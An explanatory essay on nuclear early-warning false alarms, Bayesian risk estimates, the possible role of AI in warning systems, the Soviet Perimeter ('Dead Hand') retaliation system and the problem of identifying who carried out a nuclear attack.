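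NORAD's procedure gave a crisis even more weight. According to the same book, it in effect counted strategic intelligence as equal to the satellites and the radars, and positive signs from any two of the three justified high confidence. High tension and one false alarm could therefore have produced high confidence in an attack. In the example, an alarm multiplies the odds of an attack by 99,000 and the crisis by about 1,000, so treating the two as equal would overstate the importance of the crisis about a hundredfold.

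Blair used Bayes' rule to work out how quickly a leader should change their mind. He assumed an intelligence system that misses a quarter of real threats and gives a false alarm in a quarter of cases where there is no threat, so each alarm triples the odds that the threat is real. A leader who starts by giving a terrorist attack a 0.1% probability should still put it below 10% after four alarms in a row, and above 50% only after seven. Blair concluded that ten to twenty rounds of assessment are normally necessary before belief matches reality, which is far too slow for a policy of striking first. The calculation holds only if each alarm is new evidence, so seven messages from the same faulty chip should count as one alarm.

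In 2004 Blair found some comfort in this reasoning. He thought American and Russian leaders would disbelieve a report of attack, since their countries were no longer enemies, and would wait long enough to discover the error. By 2020 he was stressing the opposite case, writing that leaders who expect a strike at the brink of war are "predisposed to believe the alarm bells". Both conclusions follow from the same rule, but the first is less reassuring now because it depended on good relations, which have since worsened.

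The American timetable leaves little time to assess a warning more than once. In Blair's version, for a Russian attack with land-based missiles, the president is briefed nine or ten minutes after launch, and radars confirm the attack between minutes 10 and 15. The first briefing may therefore depend on satellites alone. Crews had three minutes to assess an alarm. In the two episodes Blair calls the scariest, they took eight minutes, and their superiors fired them immediately for the delay.

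A high estimate of the probability of attack during a crisis can give a person reason to check the evidence urgently, but it would be much more dangerous in a machine with authority to launch. A machine set to fire when the probability passed 90% would not fire on any alarm from a single sensor in calm times, but would fire on the first such alarm in a crisis. It would be worth waiting for a second independent source, but the pressure to act on only one would be greatest during the crisis.

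### The yearly risk of a mistaken launch

In the example, a machine that fired whenever one sensor gave an alarm would launch by mistake about once every two years. If it waited for both sensors, and 1% of their false alarms had shared causes, the chance of a mistaken launch would be about 0.5% a year. That equals the assumed yearly chance of a real attack, so the machine would have to deter every attack to offset the mistaken launches it added. If 10% of the false alarms had shared causes, the chance would be about 5% a year, which is more than deterrence could offset. If the sensors' false alarms were completely independent, the chance would be so small that deterring one attack in a thousand would offset it.

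Realistic estimates have to include how leaders would respond to a warning. *Analyzing and Reducing the Risks of Inadvertent Nuclear War* (Barrett and colleagues, 2013) multiplies the rate of false alarms by the chance that an alarm reaches the president or the Russian leadership, and by the chance that they then launch. The alarm rates come from American records for 1977 to 1983, when NORAD held between 43 and 255 conferences a year on possible threats, and either none or two a year at the more serious level of threat assessment. The model also assumes that a US-Russian crisis occurs about once in 50 years, with a range of zero to three times, and lasts 13 to 30 days.

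The average result was a 2% chance per year that either country would launch in response to a false alarm. The median was 0.9%, and the 90% range ran from 0.02% to 7%. About half the average risk came from crises, although they take up only a tiny fraction of the time in the model. Assuming that leaders would never believe an alarm in calm times lowered the average to 1% and the median to 0.3%.

The model's weakest input is the chance that a leader would launch. For calm periods, the paper uses one case, the Norwegian rocket of 1995, after which Russia did not launch. It starts by treating every probability from 0 to 1 as equally likely, then applies Bayes' rule to that case, which gives an average launch probability of one third. For a crisis it has no cases, so the average stays at one half. These averages reflect a lack of data and are probably too high for leaders in peacetime. The paper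 acknowledges that some inputs are likely to be overestimates, but adds that the model leaves out many ways for the system to fail. It advises readers to give more weight to the ranges and trends than to any single figure.

History rules out very little of the range. Neither country has launched in error in the half century since 1975. The chance of such a record would be 99% if the annual risk were 0.02%, 36% if it were 2%, and below 3% only if it were about 7%, the top of the range.

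Other estimates are lower. In 2024 the Open Nuclear Network surveyed 110 experts and 41 forecasters with strong records of accuracy. The median expert gave a 5% probability of a nuclear catastrophe killing more than 10 million people by 2045, and the median forecaster 1%, according to PR Newswire's *Will Humanity Achieve a Century of Nuclear Peace*. Over about twenty years, that averages roughly 0.25% a year for the experts and 0.05% for the forecasters, counting all causes, including deliberate war. Both figures are within the model's range for mistaken launches alone, but well below its median.

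The model may be more useful for comparing ways to reduce the risk. If both countries kept their missile submarines far from each other's coasts, and each believed the other had, the median risk would fall from 0.9% to 0.3% a year. The number of false alarms would stay the same, but leaders would have more time to recognise them.

### Alarms on computer networks

The same arithmetic applies to programs that detect intruders on a computer network, though with much more data. Axelsson's *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000) considers a small installation with a few dozen computers that records 100,000 events a day, two of which are intrusions. If a program caught both intrusions and gave a false alarm on 1 harmless event in 100,000, 66% of its alarms would be real. If it caught only 70% of intrusions, 58% would be real. If it caught both but gave a false alarm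 on 1 harmless event in 1,000, it would produce 100 false alarms a day, and only 2% of its alarms would be real.

The best of these programs has the same false-alarm rate as the missile sensor in the earlier example, but its alarms have a 66% chance of being real, compared with 1% for the sensor's. The difference arises because the chance that any given event is an intrusion is 200 times the assumed chance of a missile attack in any given period. A 66% chance may be good enough for cutting off a connection, which an analyst can restore, but it would be a poor basis for breaking into someone else's computer.

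People eventually ignore alarms that are usually false. Axelsson found no experiments on this in computer security, but studies of power stations, paper mills and ships suggested that most operators would stop trusting an alarm well before half its reports were false. According to old security lore, a burglar should tamper with an alarm during working hours, when the staff are used to it going off for no reason. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches* proposes rules based on waiting time as an alternative to acting on every signal or ignoring them all.

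### Why nobody can measure the reliability of a nuclear warning system

Network defenders can check a detector against many real intrusions, but there are no recorded nuclear missile attacks on which to train or test a warning system. Countries often test missiles, and satellites can observe the launches. Engineers can use these tests to check whether a sensor detects a missile, but not whether the system can tell an attack from a test, an accident or a scientific rocket.

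False alarms are easier to count, but the rates that matter are extremely low. By a standard statistical rule, if an error has not occurred in n trials, we can be 95% confident that its rate is below 3/n. The system would therefore have to run for about 570 years without a shared false alarm to show that two sensors are wrong together less than once in 10 million ten-minute periods. After a major software change, the count would have to start again.

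Designers can fill the gap with simulated attacks, but the simulations contain their makers' assumptions about how an enemy would strike. A program trained and tested on them might score very well only because it had learned those assumptions. Such a program would probably have rated the simulated attack that reached NORAD's screens in 1979 a perfect match for a real one.

Because attacks are so rare, designers might train a program on equal numbers of attacks and non-attacks. Unless they corrected for this, the program would calculate probabilities as if half of all periods contained an attack. It would report a 99.999% chance of attack for the alarm that really means a 1% chance. An operator could then easily conclude that an attack was nearly certain.

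Some errors come from inputs unlike anything in the training data. Horowitz and colleagues note that older AI, which follows rules written by people, often performs poorly in novel situations. An adversary can also craft data that newer systems, which learn from examples, misidentify with high confidence. The Moon's echo in 1960 and the Norwegian rocket in 1995 were both new to the people who had to judge them, and the next serious false alarm may also have an unfamiliar cause.

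### Whether AI could improve warning

Paul Scharre, writing with Horowitz, nevertheless argues that automation could identify threats faster in a complex environment and so give leaders more time. The Federation of American Scientists' *Develop a Risk Assessment Framework for AI Integration into Nuclear Weapons* likewise predicts that AI will gain time by processing large volumes of satellite and radar data. In *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI* (2026), Scharre and Depp revisited their 2024 argument that AI in the nuclear chain of command brings both opportunities and risks. They found that the Pentagon was giving nuclear uses lower priority than planning and intelligence analysis.

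The case for using AI to give a president more time is stronger than the case for using it to make warnings more accurate. In five extra minutes, a slower sensor could report or a technician could find the fault. Even if AI cut one sensor's false alarms by 90%, a single alarm in the example would be only 9% likely to be real. Merging separate sources in one AI program would also add a shared cause of error.

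Tests could provide some useful evidence of how reliable an AI system would be. The system could run alongside the existing one for several years, with no power to raise an alert, while officers compared the two systems' false alarms. Its developers could also keep the raw data from past false alarms out of its training, then replay that data to see whether the system recognised them as false sooner than the crews did. The Federation of American Scientists' memo proposes tests with operators who are tired, distracted or under pressure, as well as simulated attacks on the software. Engineers could introduce faults throughout the network and count how often the AI and the other sensors give the same false alarm, to estimate how many errors they share.

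## Perimeter and retaliation after the first explosion

A nuclear explosion is much harder to misidentify than a radar track. None of the false alarms of 1979, 1980 and 1995 involved an explosion, so a machine that waited for one would not have responded to any of them. But by the time a bomb has exploded, the leaders may be dead and their communication links to the missiles may no longer work. Soviet engineers designed Perimeter, also known as the Dead Hand, to transmit a launch order even then.

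### Why the Soviet Union wanted it

In the second half of the 1960s, a Soviet government commission on how the country would use its missiles recommended riding out an attack and retaliating with whatever survived. Podvig (2025), in *Soviet and Russian false alarms and nuclear weapons incidents*, gives two reasons why launch on warning was not the main option. American missiles of the 1970s were not accurate enough to destroy most Soviet silos, and the Soviet Union had no forward-based radars, so its leaders would have had almost no time to decide. From the early 1980s, the Soviet Union aimed to launch during the attack, but still only after explosions had confirmed it.

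This seems to conflict with the account of Varfolomei Korobushin, the missile general whose timetable gave leaders more than ten minutes to decide whether to launch on early warning alone. He asked Hines and colleagues why else the country would have spent billions of roubles on such a fast control system. Podvig accepts that the equipment allowed launch on warning and disputes only that commanders meant to rely on it. Both could be right, since armies often buy options they hope not to use.

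Waiting until after an attack to retaliate depends heavily on communications. Aleksei Kalashnikov, who headed the missile forces' science and technology committee, calculated that after an all-out American attack the Soviet Union could launch only 2% of its missiles. Two research institutes estimated 6% and 10%. Andrian Danilevich, a General Staff officer who wrote much of Soviet strategy, said planners thought a tenth of the arsenal would be enough to do unacceptable damage. On Kalashnikov's figure, the Soviet deterrent fell far short of that, partly because missiles that survived might never receive an order. A single military cable linked Moscow with the Far East.

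David Hoffman, author of *The Dead Hand*, a history of the arms race, told Daily Kos (2009) that Soviet leaders also began to fear decapitation, a strike aimed at killing them, in the late 1970s, as NATO prepared to put Pershing II missiles in Europe. Because the Pershings could not reach most Soviet missiles, Vitalii Kataev, an adviser in the Communist Party's Central Committee, thought their only possible target was the leadership in Moscow.

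### The three conditions

Valery Yarynich, a colonel in the missile forces and the General Staff, helped to build Perimeter and later described it to the journalist Nicholas Thompson. In the version that ABC News' *Russia's 'Doomsday Machine' Still Ready for Action?* (2009) gives, retaliation required three things, in this order:

1. *Arming.* Officials switch the system on in a crisis.
2. *Explosions.* Seismic, radiation and air-pressure sensors detect a nuclear attack on Soviet territory.
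3. *Lost contact.* The system tries to reach the political and military leaders and gets no answer.

Arming Perimeter depends on what Podvig calls the preliminary command. In peacetime the control network physically cannot carry a launch order. The preliminary command connects the network and authorises at least one reserve command post to order a launch later, if the other conditions hold. Because the command does not launch missiles by itself, leaders could issue it without being sure of an attack. In the Soviet period, issuing it probably required a conference call between the general secretary, the defence minister and the chief of the General Staff.

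The detectors provide a check independent of the warning satellites and radars. *The Structure and Operations of Strategic Nuclear Forces*, a chapter in a 2001 book that Podvig edited, describes equipment for recording seismic signals and other effects of explosions. According to the chapter, the network itself also confirms that the supreme commander cannot be reached. If a leader answers, that leader decides whether to retaliate.

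Once all three conditions hold, the reserve post can launch with its own codes. According to The War Zone's *Putin Reveals Existence Of New Nuclear Command Bunker*, the crew would see three indicators light up and then begin the launch. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *The Whole Point of the Doomsday Machine is Lost* (2009) describes a single man in a hidden bunker with a launch button. The sources do not establish how many people would be involved, which matters because one frightened officer is a weaker safeguard than several who must agree.

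### The command rockets

An order from a bunker cannot reach the missiles if the cables and radio masts have been destroyed, so Perimeter used command rockets, which carried radio transmitters in place of warheads. According to the 2001 chapter, they would fly over the missile fields and broadcast the launch order and the release codes for 20 to 50 minutes. Silo missiles that received the signal could launch automatically, without the crew of the regimental command post. Submarines and bombers could probably receive it too, directly or through relay stations.

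The command rockets had to survive attacks that could destroy the weapons they were meant to launch. Korobushin said their silos could withstand a pressure of 240 kilograms per square centimetre, compared with a little over 100 for ordinary Soviet missile silos. Other command rockets moved on trucks.

The Soviet Union tested the chain on 13 November 1984. *Russia's Doomsday Weapons* (Blair, 1993) reconstructs the exercise from interviews with Russians who designed and operated the system, and American officials corroborated key details. From a simulated war room in Leningrad, the General Staff sent a radio station near Moscow a message that contained part of the unlock codes and enabled the station to act on its own. The station then sent the launch order to a command rocket at Kapustin Yar, in southern Russia. The rocket flew within radio range of a missile field in Kazakhstan and relayed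 the order, and an SS-18, the heaviest Soviet missile, launched toward a test range in Kamchatka. American intelligence tracked the two launches, 40 minutes apart, and saw nothing unusual in them.

The part of an automated response that launches missiles has therefore existed for more than forty years. One coded signal could launch a missile in another republic without anyone at the silo taking part. But no bomb went off in the exercise, so it did not test how well the sensors could distinguish an attack from something else.

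### Who would have given the order

Witnesses disagree about Perimeter's trigger, though they agree about its rockets. Hines and colleagues interviewed four Soviet officials about the trigger between 1992 and 1993, and Yarynich spoke publicly years later.

| Witness | Position | Account of the trigger |
|---|---|---|
| Korobushin, December 1992 | Responsible for the missile forces' control systems | Light, radioactivity and pressure would set off the rockets, and nobody needed to push a button |
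| Danilevich, December 1992 | General Staff strategist | Planners explored an automatic trigger and gave it up as too dangerous |
| Kataev, June 1993 | Central Committee adviser | A leader would unblock the system, and sensors at each rocket would then fire it |
| Surikov, September 1993 | Deputy director of the main missile research institute | His team designed an automatic trigger, but the General Staff rejected it |
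| Yarynich, 2009 | Colonel who helped to build Perimeter | A crew in a bunker had the final say |

Viktor Surikov contradicted Korobushin, who had told the Americans nine months earlier that the system was in service. Surikov said he had briefed the design to his institute's director and to the Central Committee secretary for military industry, and both approved it. He said Marshal Sergei Akhromeev, the chief of the General Staff, then rejected it on Korobushin's advice.

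A Central Committee paper from 1985, reproduced in Podvig's *Dr. Strangelove meets reality* (2006), supports Surikov's account. In it, Oleg Belyakov, who headed the committee's military industry department, complained that nobody had paid adequate attention to a proposal for a "fully automated retaliatory strike system" that the top command could activate in a crisis. An official in his position is unlikely to have asked for a system that the country already had. The date also fits the account, because Akhromeev became chief of the General Staff in September 1984.

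Another reason to believe Surikov is that a designer has little to gain by saying that the customer refused his design. Korobushin had a motive to say the opposite. He brought up the Dead Hand when Hines asked about PD-59, a 1980 American directive widely understood to include early strikes on the Soviet leadership. He answered that such strikes would have been futile, and an automatic trigger strengthened that answer. Kataev, who supported him, took part in the same conversation, so the two accounts may not be fully independent.

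Part of the disagreement may come from the word "automatic". Podvig thought that Blair had confused missiles launching automatically, without their local crews, with an automatic decision to retaliate. That cannot explain Korobushin's statement, because he named the sensors that would trigger the command rockets.

The 2001 chapter describes what may have been the rejected design. A leader would activate Perimeter at the first signs of an attack, and the rockets would launch by themselves if no order to stop arrived within a set time. This would have protected against decapitation while letting leaders cancel after a false alarm. But if a broken cable had blocked the order to stop, the rockets would have launched just as if the leaders were dead. The General Staff decided against automatic operation partly because it might have been impossible to stop the program once it was running.

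Blair describes a system closer to full automation, in which only a small team had to be present "to carry out certain mechanical procedures" and everything else ran by itself. *Previously Classified Interviews with Former Soviet Officials Reveal U.S. Strategic Intelligence Failure* (Burr and Savranskaya, 2009) cites Blair and the historian Steven Zaloga for the view that an automatic trigger became operational. Blair's team and Yarynich's crew could well be the same people, and the question is whether they were free to refuse.

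On balance, the evidence suggests that Perimeter relied on a human crew to launch. The 1985 paper, Surikov, Danilevich and Yarynich all support this, and Podvig concludes that the system never operated in the automatic mode. But he also writes that the crew's degree of autonomy at the reserve post is unknown. Officers who have trained to launch when three lights come on, and who believe that their country has just been destroyed, may not see launching as a choice.

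### The American counterpart

The United States had command rockets first. Its Emergency Rocket Communications System carried radio transmitters on rockets from the early 1960s and later on Minuteman missiles in Missouri, where they stayed until 1991. The transmitters would have broadcast launch orders to bombers, submarines and missile crews. No sensor could launch the rockets. Danilevich at first told Hines that the Americans had built the same sort of automatic system earlier, but when Hines replied that someone had to push a button to launch the American rocket, Danilevich agreed.

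The United States relied on predelegation, which gave military commanders advance authority to retaliate, where the Soviet Union relied on Perimeter's sensors and bunker crew. According to Blair, these commanders could order retaliation if they lost contact with the national authorities and saw signs of nuclear explosions on American soil, the same two conditions that Perimeter used. He dated the arrangements from the 1950s to at least the mid-1980s and presumed that they were still in force in 1993. The two systems were therefore similar in this respect, although the American one required giving more officers the authority to start a nuclear war, which the Soviet one concentrated in very few places. A few American writers now want the United States to copy the Soviet system more closely.

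### Whether Perimeter still exists

Retired Russian officers disagree about whether Perimeter stayed in service. Mikhail Timoshenko, a retired colonel, wrote that Russia took it off duty in June 1995, at American insistence, as part of the START I arms treaty. Viktor Yesin, a retired general, said in November 2018 that it was functioning and had even improved. Russian Defense Policy's *"Dead Hand" Alive and Modernized?* reports both statements. Yesin is the better witness, because he was chief of staff of the missile forces from 1994 to 1996 and would have known if the system had left service then.

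Timoshenko may have been referring to the older rockets. The 2001 chapter says that the first command rockets were modified SS-17 and SS-20 missiles, and that a version based on the SS-25 had replaced them. Thompson believed in 2009 that the system was still in place, but at a lower level of alert. The War Zone reports that at least part of it was operating in 2011. Russia most likely keeps command rockets and reserve command posts that can use them, but no public evidence shows that it has added an automatic trigger.

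Russian politicians have also invoked the system by name. In July 2025 Dmitry Medvedev, a former president who was then deputy chairman of Russia's Security Council, traded insults online with President Trump and advised him to remember how dangerous the "Dead Hand" could be, joking that it does not exist in nature. On 1 August Trump said he had ordered two nuclear submarines to move in response. Medvedev said nothing about how the system works or whether it was armed, so the exchange is poor evidence of its condition.

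### Arming the system in a crisis

Hines asked Korobushin whether an earthquake could set off the Dead Hand. Korobushin replied that the system was not on, and that leaders would activate it only in a crisis. Keeping the system off prevents an innocent event from triggering it, but this safeguard offers no protection once the system is on.

There could have been many such days. In the same conversation Kataev said that his department had regarded the early 1980s as a "pre-wartime period" and had kept someone on duty every night. If the leaders had armed Perimeter whenever they thought war was close, they might have left it armed for years. A false alarm would also have made them more likely to arm it. Podvig notes that the Soviet satellite alarm of September 1983 was the kind of event that could have started the sequence of decisions leading to retaliation.

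### Sensing an explosion

In the 1960s the United States ran the Bomb Alarm System, a network to detect nuclear explosions on its own territory and at a few bases abroad. It had optical sensors on poles around roughly a hundred cities and military sites, usually three to a site, connected by telegraph lines to the main command posts. Light from an explosion reaches a sensor 15 kilometres away almost instantly, but the blast takes about 40 seconds, so the sensor could send its report before the blast destroyed it.

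A nuclear explosion in the air produces two flashes of light. The first is very short. The shock wave, which is hot enough to be opaque, then hides the fireball behind it. As the shock wave expands, it cools and becomes transparent, and the fireball shines through in a second, much longer flash. This second flash peaks about a second after the explosion for a one-megaton bomb, and about a seventh of a second after it for a bomb the size of the one dropped on Hiroshima. Lightning and reflected sunlight do not normally follow that timing, so a light sensor can rule them out.

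The network's known errors came from its wiring. Displays at command posts showed green for a working sensor, yellow for a fault and red for an explosion. When a power failure blacked out much of the north-eastern United States in November 1965, all the sensors there should have shown yellow, but circuit faults made two of them, in different cities, show red. An officer watching the display could have thought that bombs had caused the blackout. The command centre of the federal Office of Emergency Planning reportedly went on full alert, though the military apparently did not.

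On 21 January 1968 a B-52 bomber carrying four hydrogen bombs caught fire and crashed on the sea ice near Thule, the American base in Greenland. The conventional explosives in the bombs detonated, but there was no nuclear explosion. It is uncertain whether the crash set off a false bomb alarm, because some accounts report one and others mention it only as a possibility.

The accident could have been more serious. Thule had one of the main missile-warning radars, and B-52s circled near it partly so their crews could report whether it was still standing. If one of the bombs had caused a nuclear explosion close to the base, the sensor would have shown red, the lines to the base might have gone dead, and the bomber would not have answered its radio. Each report would have been true, but together they would have looked exactly like a Soviet attack on the radar.

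Perimeter's sensors measured several effects at once, which makes a false report less likely but still possible. In February 2013 an asteroid about 20 metres across broke up over Chelyabinsk, in Russia, with the energy of roughly 400 to 500 kilotons of TNT. It produced a flash brighter than the Sun, a pressure wave that broke windows across the city, and a detectable seismic signal, but no nuclear radiation. A system that relied on light, pressure and ground shock might have registered it as a nuclear explosion, but one with the combination of sensors that Korobushin described should not have.

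### Losing contact with the leadership

A loss of communications is weaker evidence of an attack than an explosion is, because it has many possible causes. On the night of 24 November 1961, the Strategic Air Command lost its lines to NORAD and to the Thule radar at the same moment. The lines were supposed to follow separate routes, so an accidental failure of all of them seemed very unlikely. The command ordered bomber crews across the country to start their engines. The crew of a B-52 flying near Thule then reached the base by radio and reported that the base had not been attacked.

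The cause was an overheated motor at a relay station in Colorado that all the supposedly separate lines ran through. The officers had reasoned correctly from a mistaken picture of the network. A machine programmed with the same picture would have reached the same conclusion, and it could have checked with a passing aeroplane only if someone had given it that option beforehand.

Perimeter would not have launched that night even if it had been armed, because there was no explosion for its sensors to detect. The false red lights of 1965 would not have been enough to trigger a launch either, as long as the leaders still answered. Requiring both signs of an explosion and loss of contact with the leaders protects against a mistake about either one, but not against a single event that produces both.

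### What the conditions achieve together

Suppose, using invented numbers, that each day the system is armed there is a 1 in 1,000 chance of a false explosion signal and a 1 in 1,000 chance that a fault unrelated to any attack breaks contact with the leaders. The table gives the chance that both happen on the same day at least once while the system is armed. That chance depends on how often the cause of a false signal also breaks contact, and on how long the leaders keep the system armed.

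| False explosion signals that also break contact | Armed for 20 days | Armed for four years |
|---|---|---|
| None, except by coincidence | 1 in 50,000 | 1 in 680 |
| 1% | 1 in 4,500 | 1 in 60 |
| 10% | 1 in 500 | 1 in 7 |

The estimated risk is very low for a short crisis with independent faults, but years of tension with a few shared faults raise it to a level no government should accept. These estimates could be far too high for the real system, which had several kinds of sensor and many communication channels. Podvig reports that the designers wanted an unauthorised launch to be no more likely than a catastrophic collision with a large asteroid. That goal is reasonable for locks and codes, which engineers can analyse part by part, but nobody could demonstrate a similarly low risk for the whole chain of sensors, lines and people.

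A power failure, as in 1965, is one plausible shared cause, and an accident with a nuclear weapon near a command centre is a worse one. War is another, since conventional bombing could cut the leaders off and the same attack could cause an explosion at a weapons depot. The crisis that leads officials to arm the system also makes such events more likely, so arming it offers less protection than it seems to.

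In the Russia Matters version of a 2016 analysis, RAND lists the Dead Hand mistakenly indicating an attack as one of three routes to an accidental nuclear launch. RAND describes the Dead Hand as allowing a launch without real-time commands from national leaders, but does not make clear whether a crew would have to agree.

### Real explosions, unknown attackers

Even perfect sensors could show only that a nuclear explosion had happened, not who was responsible, because a seismometer records the same shock whoever built the bomb. In the 1980s the Soviet Union faced four other declared nuclear powers, the United States, Britain, France and China, and its own weapons could also have exploded by accident. A 2007 article in Slate discussed whether a terrorist bomb in Russia might trigger an old automated system and launch missiles at the United States.

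A mistake about who attacked would be hard to correct. According to Kataev, the plan assumed that the missiles would already be aimed at the enemy's economy when the command rockets flew. Leaders would thus have chosen the target before the first explosion, and the sensors would have played no part in that choice. Investigators can sometimes trace a bomb from its debris, but not in the minutes a bunker crew would have.

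During a severe crisis with the United States, an American attack would have been by far the most likely explanation for dozens of explosions across the Soviet Union, but a much less certain explanation for just one. Podvig cites a Soviet official who thought the leaders might not have retaliated for a single detonation because they would have presumed it was an accident. A rule that requires many explosions in several places would build some of that caution into the system by excluding most accidents and terrorist attacks. However, the system would then also ignore a single bomb on Moscow, the case its designers feared most.

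### Whether waiting calms leaders

Yarynich thought that Perimeter made nuclear war less likely because it let leaders wait when a warning was uncertain. Leaders who believe that retaliation will be impossible after the missiles land have a strong motive to launch at once. If they can arm Perimeter instead, they can wait, knowing that a real attack will lead to retaliation even if they die. If the warning is false, there are no explosions and they switch the system off again. In an interview for Thompson (2009), *Inside the Apocalyptic Soviet Doomsday Machine*, he said, "We remove unique responsibility from high politicians and the military."

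The logic is sound, though limited. A system of this kind could make a hasty launch less tempting, so the usual picture of a doomsday machine is misleading. Podvig takes a similar view of Soviet planning as a whole, arguing that Soviet leaders were under no pressure to use their missiles or lose them because they expected to lose many and still have enough to retaliate. One Soviet document assumed that only about 15% of mobile launchers would survive an attack, and that these could destroy 80 targets in the United States.

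The behaviour of Soviet and Russian officials supports the claim less. Surikov, who designed the automatic trigger, told Hines that well-informed leaders did not believe their forces could ride out an attack and respond effectively, and so preferred to strike first. Danilevich denied that the political leadership had ever discussed a first strike. The General Staff had also rejected Surikov's design, which may have influenced his opinion. Still, if the people closest to the system did not trust it to work, it is unlikely to have calmed their superiors.

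More recently, Yesin evidently did not think that a working Perimeter meant Russia could wait to be attacked. In the interview in which he confirmed that the system was functioning, he also warned that Russia would have few missiles left to launch by the time it came into use. He added that if the United States put medium-range missiles in Europe, Russia would have no choice but to adopt a doctrine of pre-emptive strikes.

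Official doctrine has moved in the same direction. Russia's provision for launch on warning had covered ballistic missile attacks, and in 2024 Russia extended it to a massive launch of aircraft and other air and space weapons. Podvig suspects such statements may serve mainly to keep an attacker uncertain, and thinks Russia probably still waits for explosions before retaliating. Even so, a government confident that it could retaliate after the explosions would have less reason to advertise launch on warning.

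Yarynich's argument also mostly holds without an automatic trigger. Leaders can wait if enough missiles will survive, an order can reach them, and somebody with the authority to send it will be alive. Strong silos, mobile launchers, command rockets and a protected crew meet those conditions. An automatic trigger would help only if every authorised crew had died while the sensors, computers and rockets still worked, or if the crew refused to launch. Akhromeev had to weigh those cases against the chance of a launch that nobody could stop, and he chose to keep people in the bunker.

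## Identifying who made a nuclear attack

Soviet planners assumed one enemy and chose Perimeter's targets in advance, so the system did not have to identify the attacker. Nine states now have nuclear weapons, and some have more than one nuclear-armed rival. India, for example, borders both China and Pakistan. A machine that retaliated for India would have to identify the attacker or strike a country chosen in advance. How well it could identify the attacker in time depends mainly on how the weapon arrives.

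### Missiles from silos

Missile silos cannot move, and rival states have photographed them from orbit. When a missile leaves one, warning satellites can locate it within about a minute, and the location identifies the country. Radar can be used to check the launch point, because gravity determines most of the missile's path and a computer can calculate that path backwards. Missiles on lorries can be launched from unexpected places, but usually still inside the owner's borders.

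A machine could therefore identify the launching country long before the missile landed. The size of the attack would also help identify the attacker. Matthew Bunn, a nuclear specialist at Harvard, says in Michigan Public's *Here's what experts say 'A House of Dynamite' gets wrong (and right)* (2025) that a surprise attack on the United States would probably involve multiple warheads and aim to weaken its ability to retaliate. Very few states have enough missiles for that. Attribution is thus easiest for a massive attack from land, the kind that automated retaliation is mainly meant to deter.

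Knowing where a missile was launched does not show who ordered the launch, or whether anyone did. The target is also uncertain at first. An American missile fired from the northern plains at North Korea would fly over Russia, so an automated Russian system could correctly identify the United States as the launching country and still retaliate for an attack on another country.

### Missiles from submarines

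A submarine usually launches its missiles from international waters. The United States, Russia, China, Britain, France and India all have submarines that carry nuclear ballistic missiles, and North Korea has tested missiles for such a submarine.

Satellites can narrow the list of possible attackers by comparing the heat of a missile's exhaust with records of earlier launches. This identifies the type of missile, but more than one country may have that type. British submarines carry American-made Trident missiles from a stock that Britain shares with the US Navy, so a Russian automated system that relied on the exhaust could not tell a British launch from an American one.

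Navies also try to follow each other's submarines, and their records might show that only one submarine was near the launch point. But states put second-strike weapons on submarines because submarines are hard to find. According to Reader Supported News' *The President’s Weapon*, a missile from a Russian submarine in the Atlantic could hit the White House in seven or eight minutes. In that time a machine could probably report the type of missile and a short list of states that have it. If one of those states was already in a crisis with the United States, the machine might give it a high probability of guilt, but mostly because of the crisis.

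### A single missile of unknown origin

In *A House of Dynamite*, a 2025 film directed by Kathryn Bigelow, a single intercontinental missile appears over the Pacific on course for Chicago, and nobody knows who launched it. American officials have 18 minutes before it hits. Two interceptors fail to stop it, and an aide recommends launching a large nuclear counterstrike before impact.

Specialists disagreed about whether a missile's origin could be unknown, as it is in the film *A House of Dynamite*. The Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation's *Is 'A House of Dynamite' Realistic?* (2025) calls this unlikely but not quite impossible, and says that officials would know the origin instantly if the radars were working. In TIME's *Here's How Realistic A House of Dynamite Is, According to Experts*, Dan Karbler, a former chief of staff of US Strategic Command who advised the film-makers, called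 unattributable launches "almost unheard of". He trusted the infrared satellites, but said that such cases were worth practising and that former Defense Secretary Ash Carter had rehearsed them. NTI's *Breaking Down A HOUSE OF DYNAMITE* finds the scenario plausible, partly because a cyberattack could confuse or conceal a missile's origin. Experts told the film's writer, Noah Oppenheim, that interfering with satellites was the most plausible way to carry out a surprise attack.

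Most of this disagreement is about how easily the sensors could fail. Even working sensors would establish only where the missile was launched. In the film, it is launched from somewhere in the western Pacific, according to Washington Examiner's *A House of Dynamite gets a lot wrong. A lot* (2025), so the "origin" that officials would know instantly might be just an area of ocean.

The fact that there is only one missile is also a clue. Bunn thought nobody in their right mind would fire just one at a major American city "out of a clear blue sky". If he was right, an accident or a false alarm becomes a more likely explanation. Several experts told NPR, in the article Michigan Public republished, that hackers might have created the illusion of a launch. Officials would also not know whether the warhead was nuclear, according to the Center for Arms Control and Non-Proliferation.

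Retaliating within the 18 minutes would achieve almost nothing, because it would not save Chicago and one missile could not destroy the forces that the United States would need to retaliate later. Jeffrey Lewis, a scholar of global security at Middlebury College, thought advisers would probably tell the president to ride out the attack, and Karbler also expected restraint. But only half of Oppenheim's national security contacts told him that a president would wait, while the other half said a president would certainly retaliate at once.

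A machine programmed never to retaliate for a single missile of unknown origin would do better than an impulsive president, but one programmed to strike the most likely suspect would do much worse than a patient president, and could bring an uninvolved nuclear state into a war. Someone would have had to write either rule years before the attack, without knowing its circumstances.

### Cruise missiles and aircraft

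A cruise missile is a small pilotless jet. Its engine gives off far less heat than a rocket, and it can fly 50 metres above the ground, where the Earth's curve hides it from distant radars. A radar antenna 20 metres up would first detect it about 45 kilometres away. At 900 kilometres an hour, the missile would arrive three minutes later. It can also turn, so its path in those minutes may not point back to its launcher, which could be an aircraft, ship, submarine or lorry. An automated system might be able to determine only the direction of the missile's final approach.

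Radar usually detects a high-flying aircraft much earlier. The aircraft may broadcast its identity, and a fighter pilot can go and look at it. Even so, on 1 September 1983 Soviet air defence officers mistook a Korean airliner for an American reconnaissance plane, and a fighter shot it down, killing all 269 people on board.

A country with one obvious enemy next door may easily identify who fired a cruise missile but still mistake an accident for an attack. On 9 March 2022 an unarmed Indian missile crashed in Pakistan. Pakistan's air force had tracked it from India, but India took two days to explain that a technical fault during maintenance had caused the missile to be fired accidentally. A machine set to retaliate for any missile from India would have identified the right country and retaliated anyway.

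### A bomb that arrives by ship or lorry

The warning system cannot detect a bomb hidden in a lorry or a shipping container until it explodes. In *Nuclear Forensics*, a presentation from Idaho National Laboratory, Chichester (2024) explains that seismic stations around the world would register the shock within a few seconds to about ten minutes. A machine could use such signals to estimate the explosion's location and size, but not to identify who had brought the bomb.

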